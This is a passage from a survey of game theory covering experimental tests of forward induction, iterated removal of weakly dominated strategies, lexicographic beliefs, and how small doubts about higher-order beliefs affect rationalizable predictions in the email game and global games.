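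Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, report a stricter test with 154 students in Bonn in 1989 and 1990. Player 1 could take an outside option worth 7 points to him and 4 to player 2. Otherwise, each player proposed a division of 12 points, either 6 each or 9 for player 1 and 3 for player 2. If their proposals differed, both got nothing. A player 1 who gives up 7 points cannot be aiming for 6, so player 2 should expect him to propose the unequal division and should propose it too.

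Player 1 took the outside option in 88% of plays, and fewer than 2% of plays ended in the forward-induction outcome. For comparison, player 1 had no outside option in a randomly chosen half of the rounds.

| | After player 1 gave up the outside option | When there was no outside option |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 proposed the unequal division | 57% | 11% |
| Player 2 proposed the unequal division | 18% | 4% |
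| Both proposed the equal division | 38% | 86% |
| Their proposals differed | 49% | 14% |

Players who gave up the option made much more demanding proposals, and player 2 gave way more often too, as forward induction suggests. But these choices come only from the few people who entered and those they met, and player 2 still insisted on the equal division 82% of the time. At these rates, entering and proposing the unequal division yielded about 1.6 points on average, compared with 7 for staying out. In sessions where player 1 had tried forward induction more often, player 2 later gave way more often, though never often enough to make entering worthwhile.

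Some players may care about fairness as well as points. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's estimates from other bargaining experiments imply that 40% to 70% of people would rather have nothing than accept 3 points when the other player gets 9. Entering is unprofitable if even two-ninths of people are like this, since an entrant would then get 9 points at most seven-ninths of the time. A player 1 who expects this can rationally stay out, so the result does not refute the theory for players who care only about their own points, as with generous players in the centipede game.

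Balkenborg and Nagel considered whether simple uncertainty could explain the result. If player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to make either choice, he expects at most 4.5 points from entering, so he stays out. But the same reasoning would keep him out of the game with payoffs of 3 and 1, and other researchers have found that forward induction predicts well in games like that. Those games have no equal division to attract both players, so Balkenborg and Nagel think fairness matters.

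### Burning money and moving first

In some games, forward induction lets a player benefit from an option that nobody uses. Suppose players 1 and 2 play the coordination game above without the outside option, but player 1 can first publicly destroy 1 unit of his own payoff.

If player 1 burns the money and plays B, he gets at most 0. He could instead keep it and choose T with probability one-quarter and B with probability three-quarters, which is worth 0.75 on average whatever player 2 does. A rational player 1 who burns money must therefore plan to play T, so player 2 answers with L and player 1 gets 2. Keeping the money and playing B is then also irrational, because it gives him at most 1. Player 2 should therefore expect T even if player 1 keeps the money, so player 1 keeps it, plays T and gets 3.

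Extensive-form rationalizability reaches this outcome, but only after five rounds. According to Battigalli and Siniscalchi, a simpler procedure proposed by Stalnaker does not, because it assumes that players believe their opponents are rational without attributing higher degrees of sophistication to them. Few people in other experiments showed even four steps of reasoning, so it would be surprising if many followed this argument to the end.

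*Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages* (Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, 2005) studies money burning in the laboratory. Its title refers to an important alternative to the forward-induction explanation. Both players may feel that whoever moves first is entitled to the better outcome, even when the first move carries no information.

Other results also suggest that the order of moves matters in itself. Balkenborg and Nagel cite experiments in which forward induction predicted well when people saw the game as a sequence of moves, but poorly when they saw the same game as a table. In a market-entry experiment by Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), an incumbent could invest in capacity before a potential entrant made its decision. Forward induction predicted an advantage for the entrant in one version, but the incumbent usually kept the market. In another version, the incumbent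 usually kept it even without investing. The researchers still found strong evidence that forward induction influenced most participants, so people may reason this way but give more weight to an expectation that the first mover wins.

### Experiments with signaling games and perfect information

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the intuitive criterion in the early 1990s with games that resembled the beer–quiche example. People often settled on the equilibrium that the criterion selects. But when they changed the payoffs so that early experience favored the equilibrium that the criterion rejects, people tended to settle on that one instead. Play in the first experiments may therefore have agreed with the criterion because people adjusted to earlier results, not because receivers asked who could gain from an unexpected message.

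In 1994 Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter used a series of signaling games to compare increasingly strict refinements. In each game, one equilibrium passed a test that another failed. Players tended to choose the more refined equilibrium in the comparisons up to divinity, but not consistently for stricter refinements, and the results depended on the game. The receivers' choices usually matched a Nash equilibrium, but no single decision rule explained the senders' choices. A refinement can therefore predict fairly well even if players do not use the reasoning behind it.

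Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, removed several of these complications. Fifty students in Groningen played games against a computer in which a marble dropped through trapdoors into bins representing the payoffs. The computer often made a surprising first move. The researchers told the students that the computer always played a best reply to some plan it attributed to them, and that it did not learn from earlier games. The students therefore had no reason to see the first move as a slip or an attempt to build trust.

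One of the games was Reny's four-move example, in which forward induction implies that the second player should pass. Another was a centipede game that differed only in two of the computer's payoffs, where forward induction implies that the second player should stop. Of the 50 students, 42 passed at least as often in Reny's game as in the centipede game, which seems to support forward induction.

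The students also played a shortened version of Reny's game that began at their own first move. The computer had not given up anything in this version, so forward induction recommends stopping. Students who drew conclusions from the computer's first move in the full game should therefore have passed less often in the shortened one. Instead, 24 students passed more often in the shortened game, and only six passed more often in the full game, four of them by a small margin.

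The students seem to have considered what the computer would do after their own decision, not what it had already given up. In both Reny's game and the centipede game, the computer could later take a certain payoff or gamble on getting 4. The certain payoff was 2 in Reny's game and 3 in the centipede game, so students could reasonably expect the computer to gamble more often in Reny's game. Several explained their choices this way at the end. Only one student both played as forward induction predicts and described reasoning that resembled forward induction.

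## Ruling out weakly dominated strategies

Backward and forward induction concern players who move in turn. Many refinements also require that no player use a weakly dominated strategy, a test that works even when everyone moves at once. Suppose three voters choose between two candidates by majority, and all of them prefer the first. Everyone voting for the second candidate is a Nash equilibrium, because no voter can change the result alone. But voting for the first candidate is never worse and is better if the other two votes split, so any voter who thinks a split is even slightly possible will vote for the first.

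A strategy is not weakly dominated if and only if it is a best reply to some belief that gives every combination of the opponents' strategies a positive probability. Ruling out weakly dominated strategies therefore captures caution, in the sense that players treat no combination as impossible. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) note in *Admissibility in Games* that it also gives sharp predictions in many applications, and list auctions, voting and price competition among the games in which weak dominance matters.

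### Perfection through mistakes

Selten's trembling-hand perfection is the standard way to build this caution into an equilibrium. An equilibrium is perfect if some sequence of strategy profiles, each giving every option positive probability, converges to it, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to every profile in the sequence. Suppose each of the other two voters means to choose the second candidate but independently slips with probability ε. Their votes then split with probability 2ε(1 − ε), in which case the third voter decides the outcome. Voting for the first candidate is therefore strictly better for that voter, however small ε is, so the bad equilibrium is not perfect.

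In a two-player game written as a table, the trembling-hand perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. With three or more players, trembling-hand perfection can also rule out some equilibria without weakly dominated strategies, because it requires all players to expect the same mistakes and to treat different players' mistakes as independent.

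The test removes weakly dominated strategies only once. It seems natural to repeat it, as with strict dominance. If Ann knows that Bob avoids weakly dominated strategies, she should avoid any strategy that is weakly dominated once those strategies are removed, and so on. Theorists call this iterated admissibility, and some thought it followed from common knowledge that players are cautious.

### Caution against certainty

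Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, showed that it does not follow, and that the assumption can even be self-contradictory. In a small game that illustrates this, Bob can lock his office in the evening or leave it open, and locking it is no trouble. Ann, who is responsible for security, can inspect the office or go home. Her payoff is listed first.

| | Bob locks | Bob leaves it open |
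|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes home** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann inspects** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Leaving the office open is weakly dominated by locking it, since it is worse for Bob if Ann inspects and no better if she goes home. If Bob is cautious, he therefore locks the office, and if Ann is certain of this, she goes home. But if Bob is certain that she will go home, he no longer has a reason to lock it.

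Samuelson supposes that each player might choose any strategy that is not weakly dominated given what the opponent might do. If Ann might inspect, Bob will certainly lock, so Ann will certainly go home. If she will certainly go home, Bob might leave the office open, so she might inspect. Either way, the supposition leads to a contradiction, much as it did for the three hotel guests who were avoiding each other.

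The problem arises because Ann must consider an open office possible if she is cautious, but impossible if she is certain that Bob is cautious. Samuelson remarks that one should expect two such ideas to conflict.

One could avoid the contradiction by letting players use only some of the strategies that caution allows, so that Bob always locks. Samuelson replies that something other than caution would then have to explain why Bob never leaves the office open. In *Weakly Dominated Strategies*, Samet considers a weaker requirement, that players avoid only strategies that are weakly dominated given what they know, and proves that common knowledge of this does not imply iterated removal either.

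### When the order of removal matters

Iterated removal has another odd feature, which strict dominance lacks.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B for Ann, who chooses the row. If a theorist removes T first, R weakly dominates L for Bob, and Ann ends up with 2. If the theorist removes B first, L weakly dominates R, and Ann ends up with 1. Removing T and B together leaves Ann with only M and Bob with both columns, so Ann could get 1 or 2. Most writers avoid this dependence on order by removing all weakly dominated strategies in each round.

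A strictly dominated strategy stays strictly dominated as other strategies are eliminated, so the order of eliminating such strategies cannot matter. A weakly dominated strategy may do worse against only one of the opponent's strategies, and eliminating that opposing strategy means the weakly dominated one is no longer dominated. Choosing an order here amounts to assuming which mistake Ann is more likely to make, which Bob cannot infer from her rationality. If he expects her to play M but thinks she is more likely to play T by mistake than B, he should play L, and if he thinks B is the more likely mistake, he should play R.

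### Almost certain belief

One repair is to let players be almost certain of each other's rationality. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet brought *p*-belief to game theory. A player *p*-believes something if they give it a probability of at least *p*. Suppose Ann and Bob are rational and cautious. Their rationality and caution are common *p*-belief if each *p*-believes that the other is rational and cautious, each *p*-believes that the other is rational and cautious and holds this belief, and so on.

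The contradiction then disappears. Ann thinks Bob will very likely lock, so she goes home. Bob thinks she will very likely go home but isn't certain, so he locks.

If *p* is close enough to 1, common *p*-belief in cautious rationality allows exactly the strategies that survive one round of removing weakly dominated strategies followed by repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* (Dekel and Fudenberg, 1990) introduced this procedure, and Tilman Börgers connected it to almost common knowledge in 1994. Ben-Porath later derived the same procedure from common belief in rationality at the start of a game with perfect information.

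The outside-option game, written here as a single table, shows why it stops there.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Enter and play T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Enter and play B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Staying out strictly dominates entering and playing B. With B gone, L weakly dominates R, so a second round of weak removal would eliminate R, and player 1 would enter and play T, which is the forward-induction outcome. But suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 stays out with probability 98%, plays T with probability 1% and plays B with probability 1%. She is 99% sure that he is rational, yet her expected payoff is 1.99 from R and 1.97 from L. Making her surer of his rationality does not change which is better as long as B remains about as likely as T. She may therefore play R, and if player 1 expects this, he stays out.

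Dekel and Fudenberg derived the procedure by supposing that players have slight doubts about each other's payoffs. In their proof, each player is either "sane", with the payoffs of the original game, or "crazy" and indifferent between all outcomes. With two players, there might be a 99% chance that both are sane and a 0.5% chance for each that only he or she is, so a sane player is about 99.5% sure that the opponent is sane too. Dekel and Fudenberg apply iterated weak removal to such games and let the chance of craziness shrink to zero. The strategies that can survive in the limit are exactly those that survive one round of weak removal followed by rounds of strict removal. The first round is unaffected by the doubts because players know their own payoffs. Later rounds depend on the opponent's payoffs, and a small doubt about those can overturn a weak dominance but not a strict one.

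The result can be permissive. Dekel and Fudenberg point out that it allows cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma repeated a known number of times, although no Nash equilibrium of that game leads to cooperation.

How close *p* must be to 1 depends on the game. Ann goes home if she is at least 50% sure that Bob has locked the office. If her payoff from going home while the office is open were −9 instead of 0, she would have to be at least ten-elevenths sure. Dekel and Siniscalchi dislike this because it tailors the assumption about beliefs to each game. Frick and Romm also point out, in *Rational behavior under correlated uncertainty*, that when players are uncertain about the state of the world as well, the justification is very sensitive to how the theorist models the small doubts.

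### Ranked beliefs

The other repair lets a player treat some events as infinitely less likely than others but still possible. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, worked out the decision theory. A player has a finite list of hypotheses, each a probability distribution. She compares strategies by their expected payoffs under the first hypothesis, uses the second only to break ties, the third to break any that remain, and so on. Caution means that every possibility has positive probability under at least one hypothesis.

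In the office game, Bob's first hypothesis can be that Ann goes home and his second that she inspects. Locking and not locking are equally good for him under the first, and locking is better under the second, so he locks. Ann's first hypothesis can be that he locks and her second that he doesn't, so she goes home.

A companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991), used such lists to characterize trembling-hand perfection and Myerson's stricter version of it. The refinement can therefore be justified by players using unlikely possibilities to break ties, without assuming that anyone makes mistakes.

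Brandenburger and colleagues used ranked beliefs to justify further rounds of removal. In their terms, a player *assumes* something if she considers it infinitely more likely than its opposite. In the outside-option game, no belief makes entering and playing B rational, while T is rational for a player 1 who expects L. If player 2 assumes that player 1 is rational, she must therefore consider T infinitely more likely than B, even if she considers staying out infinitely more likely than either. L and R give her the same payoff if he stays out, and L gives her more if he plays T, so she plays L. If player 1 assumes that she reasons this way, he enters.

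They proved this for any number of rounds. Suppose that each player is rational and cautious, assumes that the other is too, assumes that the other is and makes the same assumption in return, and so on for *m* steps. The players may then choose exactly the strategies that survive *m* + 1 rounds of removing weakly dominated strategies.

The theorem requires a model that contains every possible cautious ranking. As with strong belief in rationality, the argument for L fails if no player 1 in the model expects L.

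An example by Pierpaolo Battigalli shows why the model must also contain some players who are not cautious. In it, Bob gets 0 from L and 1 from C or R, whatever Ann does. Ann's payoffs are as follows.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **M** | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 3 | 2 | 2 |

D survives every round of weak removal. If Ann assumes that Bob is rational, she can choose D only if her first hypothesis makes C and R equally likely, so that all three rows are worth 2. The hypothesis that breaks the tie must give L some probability, and R too, because U is better than D against L alone. But a Bob who plays L is irrational, and Ann ranks all rational Bobs above irrational ones, so the Bob who plays R in this hypothesis must also be irrational. Since R is always a best reply, he can be irrational only by ruling something out. Ann can therefore justify D only if she thinks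 Bob might not be cautious.

### Running out of hypotheses

Brandenburger and colleagues proved that even an endless sequence of these assumptions cannot yield the full iterated procedure in a model that contains every cautious ranking and in which similar players have similar beliefs. The only exceptions are trivial games in which neither player's choice ever affects their own payoff.

Ann must consider rational Bobs infinitely more likely than irrational ones. Among the rational Bobs, she must consider those who assume that she is rational infinitely more likely than those who don't, and so on. In a model this rich, some Bobs meet each condition but fail the next, so every step needs its own place on her list. A list of ten hypotheses has room for at most nine steps, because nothing ranks above her first hypothesis. No finite list can therefore cover every step. Common belief in rationality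 avoids this problem, because a player can give probability 1 to all the conditions at once. *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption* (Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi, 2016) shows that the impossibility remains if the hypotheses on the list may overlap.

This hardly matters for any particular finite game. Weak removal stops after some number of rounds, so a finite number of steps is enough to justify the result. But that number differs between games, and Brandenburger and colleagues had hoped for one condition that would cover every game.

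Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, took the impossibility to suggest that iterated weak removal makes sense only if players have prior knowledge of each other, which would make it a much stronger concept than iterated strict removal. Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, cast doubt on this reading by showing that the endless sequence of assumptions is possible in a model that still contains every ranking, if similar players are not required to have similar beliefs. In any such model where the sequence is possible, the players choose exactly the strategies that survive iterated weak removal.

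Their solution depends on a detail in the definition of assuming. To assume something, Ann has to give weight to every part of it, and what counts as a part depends on which of Bob's possible states of mind are close to each other in the model. A finer division requires more caution. Keisler and Lee show that two models can contain the same beliefs, beliefs about beliefs and so on, but divide them differently, so that the endless sequence is possible in one and impossible in the other. The sequence is therefore ruled out by how much caution a model requires, not by how little the players know about each other.

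This is less than Brandenburger and colleagues wanted, because Keisler and Lee's model depends on the game. They leave open whether a single model could work for all games with the same strategies. According to their survey, a 2015 paper by Yang achieves this by weakening the definition, so that Ann only has to give weight to the parts that differ in what Bob does, not in what he believes.

### What rationality contributes

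Maximizing expected payoff does not justify even one round of removing weakly dominated strategies. If Bob is certain that Ann will go home, he can rationally leave his office open. Removal also requires players to be cautious, which is easy to accept because a weakly dominated strategy always has an alternative that never does worse.

Trembling-hand perfection combines caution with equilibrium. Dekel and Siniscalchi describe the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure as its counterpart for players who may disagree about what play and what mistakes to expect. Going from the procedure to trembling-hand perfection requires players to have correct beliefs about each other, which neither caution nor common belief in rationality guarantees.

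Iterated weak removal requires more than caution and almost certain belief in rationality, because it depends on how players compare events they consider unlikely. Player 2 has to think that an opponent who hopes for L is infinitely more likely than one who has misread the rules or has unusual payoffs. She may have grounds for this if she knows that her opponent understands the game and wants the money, but it is not enough that he is probably rational. Among people in general, mistakes are too common to be treated as infinitely less likely. Some of the students in Nagel's guessing game, for example, chose weakly dominated numbers.

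## Predictions when common knowledge is slightly imperfect

Slight doubts about payoffs weaken the case for iterated removal of weakly dominated strategies because they leave players with more choices. In other games, slight doubts leave each player with only one rationalizable choice. That choice can depend on doubts too remote for any observer to detect, which is a problem for refinements.

### Messages that go missing

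Ariel Rubinstein's email game (1989) is the best-known example. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) gives a version with simple numbers. Two players each decide whether to attack. Holding back gives a player 0. In normal conditions, attacking gives 2/5 if the other player also attacks and −3/5 if not. A player who thinks the other will attack with probability *q* therefore expects *q* − 3/5 from attacking, and should attack if *q* is at least 3/5. If the players have common knowledge that conditions are normal, both choices are rationalizable.

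Now suppose there is a one-half chance that conditions are bad, in which case a player who attacks loses 2/5 even if the other attacks too, and 7/5 if the other does not. Only player 1 learns the conditions. If they are normal, the players' computers automatically send messages back and forth, starting with player 1's, until a message is lost. Each message has a one-half chance of being lost. Each player sees how many messages his own computer has sent and received, and then both choose simultaneously whether to attack.

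If player 2 has received no message, either conditions are bad, which had a probability of one-half, or they are normal and the first message was lost, which had a probability of one-quarter. She therefore assigns probability two-thirds to bad conditions, in which case player 1 will hold back. Even if he would attack in normal conditions, her expected payoff from attacking is only (2/3)(−7/5) + (1/3)(2/5) = −4/5, so she holds back.

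If player 1 has sent one message and received no reply, either his message or her reply was lost. The first is again twice as likely as the second, so he is two-thirds sure that she received nothing and will hold back. Attacking is worth at most 1/3 − 3/5 = −4/15 to him, so he holds back too. Player 2 reasons the same way if she has received one message and no answer to her reply, and the argument continues through any number of messages. After ten messages, both players know that conditions are normal, know that the other knows, and so on for many steps, but neither attacks.

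Suppose instead that conditions are either normal or excellent, and that under excellent conditions attacking gives a payoff of 6/5 if the other player also attacks and 1/5 if not. Player 1 then attacks whenever conditions are excellent, and by the same reasoning, everyone attacks.

| Situation | Most that attacking can be worth if the alternative is bad conditions | Least that attacking can be worth if the alternative is excellent conditions |
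|---|---|---|
| Player 1 learns that conditions are not normal | −2/5 | 1/5 |
| Player 2 has received nothing | −4/5 | 3/5 |
| Either player has sent a message and had no answer | −4/15 | 1/15 |

After many messages, the players' beliefs in the two games differ only at high orders, in long chains of what someone might think someone else thinks. Yet the players must hold back in one game and attack in the other.

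### Noisy observations

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a similar effect in 1993 in what theorists now call global games. Suppose the payoff is θ from attacking together and θ − 1 from attacking alone, with θ = 2/5 under normal conditions. If the players have common knowledge of a θ between 0 and 1, both attacking and both holding back are equilibria. Suppose instead that each player receives a signal of θ with a small error, and that θ could also be below 0 or above 1. Carlsson and van Damme showed that each player then has only one rationalizable choice after a signal above 1/2, to attack, and only one after a signal below 1/2, to hold back.

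To see why, suppose all values of θ were equally likely beforehand. A player whose signal is below 0 expects to lose by attacking whatever the other does, so she holds back. A player whose signal is exactly 0 thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be lower or higher. The other therefore holds back with probability at least one-half, and attacking is worth at most −1/2. This also rules out attacking at signals slightly above 0. Repeating the argument from each new boundary rules out attacking at every signal below 1/2. Attacking is always best at signals above 1, and the same reasoning starting there shows that players attack at every signal above 1/2.

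With the noise, players therefore make the risk-dominant choice, which is the best reply to an opponent equally likely to choose either action. When θ is 2/5, both players hold back, although both would gain from attacking together. Carlsson and van Damme argued that theorists should select the risk-dominant equilibrium even when the players have common knowledge of θ.

However, the selection depends on the kind of noise. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied players who also see a public signal much less accurate than their private ones. In the limit as the noise vanishes, a public signal of 0.6 lowers the boundary in Weinstein and Yildiz's version of this model to about 0.3, and a public signal of 0.4 raises it to about 0.7. Two players whose private signals are very close to 0.4 would therefore attack in the first case and hold back in the second. Although it is less accurate about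 θ, the public signal gives the players more information about each other.

*Common belief foundations of global games* (2016) traces uniqueness to rank beliefs, the probabilities that players assign to being more optimistic than the other player. Each player has only one rationalizable action whenever the players are approximately commonly certain of these beliefs. In the argument above, each player assigns probability one-half to having the higher signal, and everyone knows this.

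### Any rationalizable choice can be the only one

Weinstein and Yildiz generalized the email game to all games with finitely many players and actions, provided that each action is dominant under some possible payoffs. By their structure theorem, for any rationalizable action of a player in a finite model and any number *k*, the player's beliefs can be changed so that the first *k* orders stay almost the same but that action becomes the only rationalizable one. Common belief in rationality still holds exactly, and only the beliefs about payoffs change.

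The proof changes beliefs only at a level that the theorist has not observed. Suppose conditions are normal and the theorist wants attacking to be Ann's only rationalizable choice. Suppose also that Ann knows conditions are normal but is certain that Bob thinks they are excellent. Bob would then attack whatever he believes about her, so she attacks too. Her beliefs differ from common knowledge only in what she thinks Bob believes. To move the difference up one level, suppose instead that Ann is certain that Bob knows conditions are normal but thinks that she thinks they are excellent. He would then expect her to attack, so he would attack, and so does she. Repeating this step produces beliefs for Ann that match common knowledge up to any chosen order but still leave attacking as her only rationalizable choice. Starting from bad conditions instead makes holding back her only rationalizable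 choice.

Some actions are best only for a player who is unsure what the opponent will do. If Ann had a third option that was best when Bob was equally likely to attack or hold back, the theorist could have her believe that he was equally likely to be someone who must attack or someone who must hold back. If an action only ties for best, the theorist first breaks the tie by having Ann put slightly more probability on payoffs that make that action dominant.

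If an action is the only rationalizable one, it remains so after any sufficiently small change in beliefs. Several actions are rationalizable only at the boundaries between regions of beliefs that each lead to a single action. These cases are exceptional in the sense that beliefs with a single rationalizable action always lie arbitrarily close to them, but Weinstein and Yildiz warn that they are not necessarily improbable.

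When a player has only one rationalizable action, any refinement of rationalizability must select it. Suppose a theorist can measure players' beliefs only up to some finite order and with a small error. A refinement that favours the equilibrium with the highest payoffs predicts an attack when θ is 2/5, but the theorist cannot rule out that the players are in the email game with bad conditions, where holding back is the only rationalizable action. A refinement that favours risk dominance predicts that they hold back, but they could be in the game with excellent conditions, where they must attack. In general, a refinement's prediction remains true under every change in beliefs that the theorist cannot detect exactly when it is true of all rationalizable strategies, and then the theorist could have made it without the refinement.

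In 1988, Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine had shown that slight changes to the payoffs can make any equilibrium strict, meaning that each player would lose by changing strategy. In the table of the entry game, for example, if the incumbent got 2.01 instead of 2 from planning to fight an entrant that stays out, the empty threat would be part of a strict equilibrium. A refinement that keeps all strict equilibria therefore cannot robustly exclude that equilibrium. The structure theorem also covers refinements that reject some strict equilibria, such as risk dominance, and it applies to all rationalizable strategies, including those that are not part of any equilibrium.

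### Limiting what players may doubt

The structure theorem assumes that every action could be dominant under some payoffs, which amounts to giving up all common knowledge about payoffs. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that this is often unnecessarily demanding, since a theorist may doubt that the players agree about the incumbent's costs without doubting that they prefer more money to less. Penta considers the actions that can be the only rationalizable one for some player under the doubts that the theorist allows. If such an action is rationalizable for a player because she expects her opponents to choose such actions themselves, nearby beliefs make it her only rationalizable choice. This result need not hold for other actions.

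*Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Ziwei Wang, 2026) shows how much the permitted doubts matter. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or enter the following game, in which the players choose at the same time. Player 1's payoff is listed first, and only he knows the number ω.

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
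| **Player 1 chooses left** | 3, 3 | ω, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses right** | −ω, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the players start with common belief that ω is 0. Player 1 may then enter and choose left, enter and choose right, or stay out because he thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose left or right, which makes his expected payoff from entering only 1.5.

Now suppose there is a remote possibility that ω is 4. If ω is 4, entering and choosing left is dominant for player 1, so a player 2 who thinks ω is 4 chooses left, and a player 1 who expects this enters and chooses left even if ω is 0. No doubt of this kind makes any other choice the only rationalizable one. Wang calls a prediction robust if, when the theorist's model of the players' beliefs is slightly wrong, it still includes something they could rationally do. The sharpest robust prediction here is that player 1 enters and both choose left.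 If ω could also be −4, however, doubts can make any of player 1's three options the only rationalizable one, and no robust refinement is possible.

Wang proves that the structure theorem holds for games in which players move in turn exactly when every strategy that is rationalizable for some player is the only rationalizable one for some player with the same private information about payoffs. The result assumes common belief in rationality at the beginning of the game. Strong belief in rationality, the basis of forward induction, robustly refines the predictions of that assumption under any restriction on doubts. But it excludes nothing more if the theorist permits all doubts about payoffs. In the outside-option game, player 2 could then explain entry by supposing that player 1 likes the outcome he gets from playing B.

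Wang also applies the method to the beer–quiche game by allowing a remote possibility that the receiver already knows whether the sender is surly or a wimp.

1. A receiver who knows the sender's type fights wimps and leaves surly senders alone, whatever they have for breakfast.
2. A sender who thinks the receiver knows chooses the breakfast he likes best, so surly senders drink beer and wimps eat quiche.
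3. A receiver who does not know the type, but expects senders to think this way, fights only those who eat quiche.
4. A wimp who expects that response drinks beer to avoid the duel.

When fewer than half of senders are wimps, the sharpest robust prediction is that both types drink beer and the receiver fights only quiche eaters. The intuitive criterion selects the same outcome but, unlike Wang's argument, it requires players to expect a particular equilibrium. If at least half of senders are wimps, a wimp may choose either breakfast.

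Doubts about whether a player can see the other's choice can also narrow predictions. Wang shows that it is always robust to predict that each player will choose either what they would choose if they moved first and the other could see it, or the best reply to what the other would choose if moving first in the same way. In the game where the payoff is 10 for meeting at the café and 1 for meeting at the park, either player would go to the café if they moved first, and the other's best reply would be to go there too. The prediction therefore excludes the park, which common belief in rationality could not exclude.

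### Longer games

In a game with several moves, a plan can't be strictly better than one that differs from it only at points play never reaches, so the original theorem doesn't apply directly. Yi-Chun Chen extended it in 2012, assuming only that the players might have any payoffs from the possible endings.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, extended their 2007 structure theorem to games without a fixed end. In one of their examples, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and both prefer to agree sooner. Subgame perfection predicts one division, which helped make this bargaining game popular with economists. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that any division can be made the only rationalizable outcome by slightly changing the players' beliefs about payoffs. They reach a similar conclusion for repeated games with patient players, even if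 it is common knowledge that the same game is being repeated and how much the players discount the future.

Players whose beliefs are slightly perturbed may not expect the outcome that occurs, though. In a Prisoners' Dilemma played twice, it is rationalizable to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's first move. Nearby beliefs can make this the only rationalizable plan, so two players with such beliefs cooperate in both rounds. But a player who cooperates in the last round must have changed her mind about the payoffs after seeing the other cooperate. Since she was almost sure of the original payoffs at the start, she must have thought the other was unlikely to cooperate. For strategies that are part of an equilibrium, Weinstein and Yildiz can avoid this problem by choosing beliefs under which the players do expect the outcome.

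### What counts as a small change

In the structure theorem, two sets of beliefs are close if they almost agree up to a high order. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris instead require the original payoffs to have a high probability before anyone learns anything. By that standard, the email games above are far from common knowledge, because the initial probability of normal conditions is only one-half.

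This requirement excludes some of the selections. Suppose bad conditions have a prior probability of 1% and one message in a thousand is lost. If player 2 receives nothing, she is about 91% sure that conditions are bad, so she holds back, and the chain continues as before. But no version of the game with excellent conditions that meets the requirement makes everyone attack. A player whose last message got no answer can count on the other attacking only if that message was lost, and this must be at least three-fifths likely for him to attack. That requires more than a third of messages to be lost. A lost message could then explain why player 2 received nothing, and she would be certain to attack only if excellent conditions had a prior probability above one-seventh. Kajii and Morris proved more generally that nearby models in their sense can select holding back here but cannot select attacking.

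Weinstein and Yildiz think this approach is appropriate when an earlier stage with known probabilities really exists, such as in a market where traders know how often orders fail. They think many situations have no such stage, and that theorists invent one to describe beliefs players already have. An outsider who observes only those beliefs then cannot tell what the prior probability was.

An outside theorist may still think some models are more likely than others. Suppose the theorist assigns 98% probability to common knowledge of normal conditions and 1% to each of the two email games. If the theorist then learns that the players' knowledge is as deep as ten messages would make it, the combined probability of the email games falls to about one in fifty thousand. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that such a theorist can use a refinement to make sharper predictions. Their theorem is therefore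 a stronger objection to someone who wants predictions guaranteed to hold in every model that fits the observations than to someone who is content to be right in most cases.

Common *p*-belief is another way to measure closeness to common knowledge. Equilibria remain approximate equilibria when the players have common *p*-belief in the payoffs for a high enough *p*. But this condition fails in the email game, because every player who has received no reply thinks their last message was more likely than not lost. Checking for common *p*-belief also requires knowing the whole hierarchy of beliefs.

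### Players who might stop reasoning

The structure theorem also assumes that players form beliefs about each other's beliefs at every level, and that they commonly believe everyone does so. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, drop the second assumption. In their example, investing together pays 2 in a good state and −1 in a bad one, while investing alone pays 1 in the good state and −2 in the bad one. A player who thinks the states are equally likely expects 1/2 from investing if the other player also invests, and −1/2 otherwise.

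Suppose this player forms beliefs only about the state and thinks the other might do anything. Either choice is then rationalizable, and remains so if her beliefs change slightly, because she has no higher-order beliefs that could rule one out. Now consider a player who can reason without limit but thinks he is facing her. Since she could make either choice, so could he, even if his beliefs change slightly. The same argument applies to a player who thinks she is facing him, and so on for any number of steps. Both choices can therefore be robustly rationalizable for players who reason without limit and believe, to any chosen finite order, that others do too.

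For some models of this kind, Heifetz and Kets prove that every strict equilibrium is robust. In the attack game with θ = 2/5, the prediction that both players attack and the prediction that both hold back then each survive small errors about beliefs. Choosing between them requires a refinement, which no longer conflicts with robustness. According to *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté*, this robustness persists even if limited reasoning is only an "extremely remote rumor".

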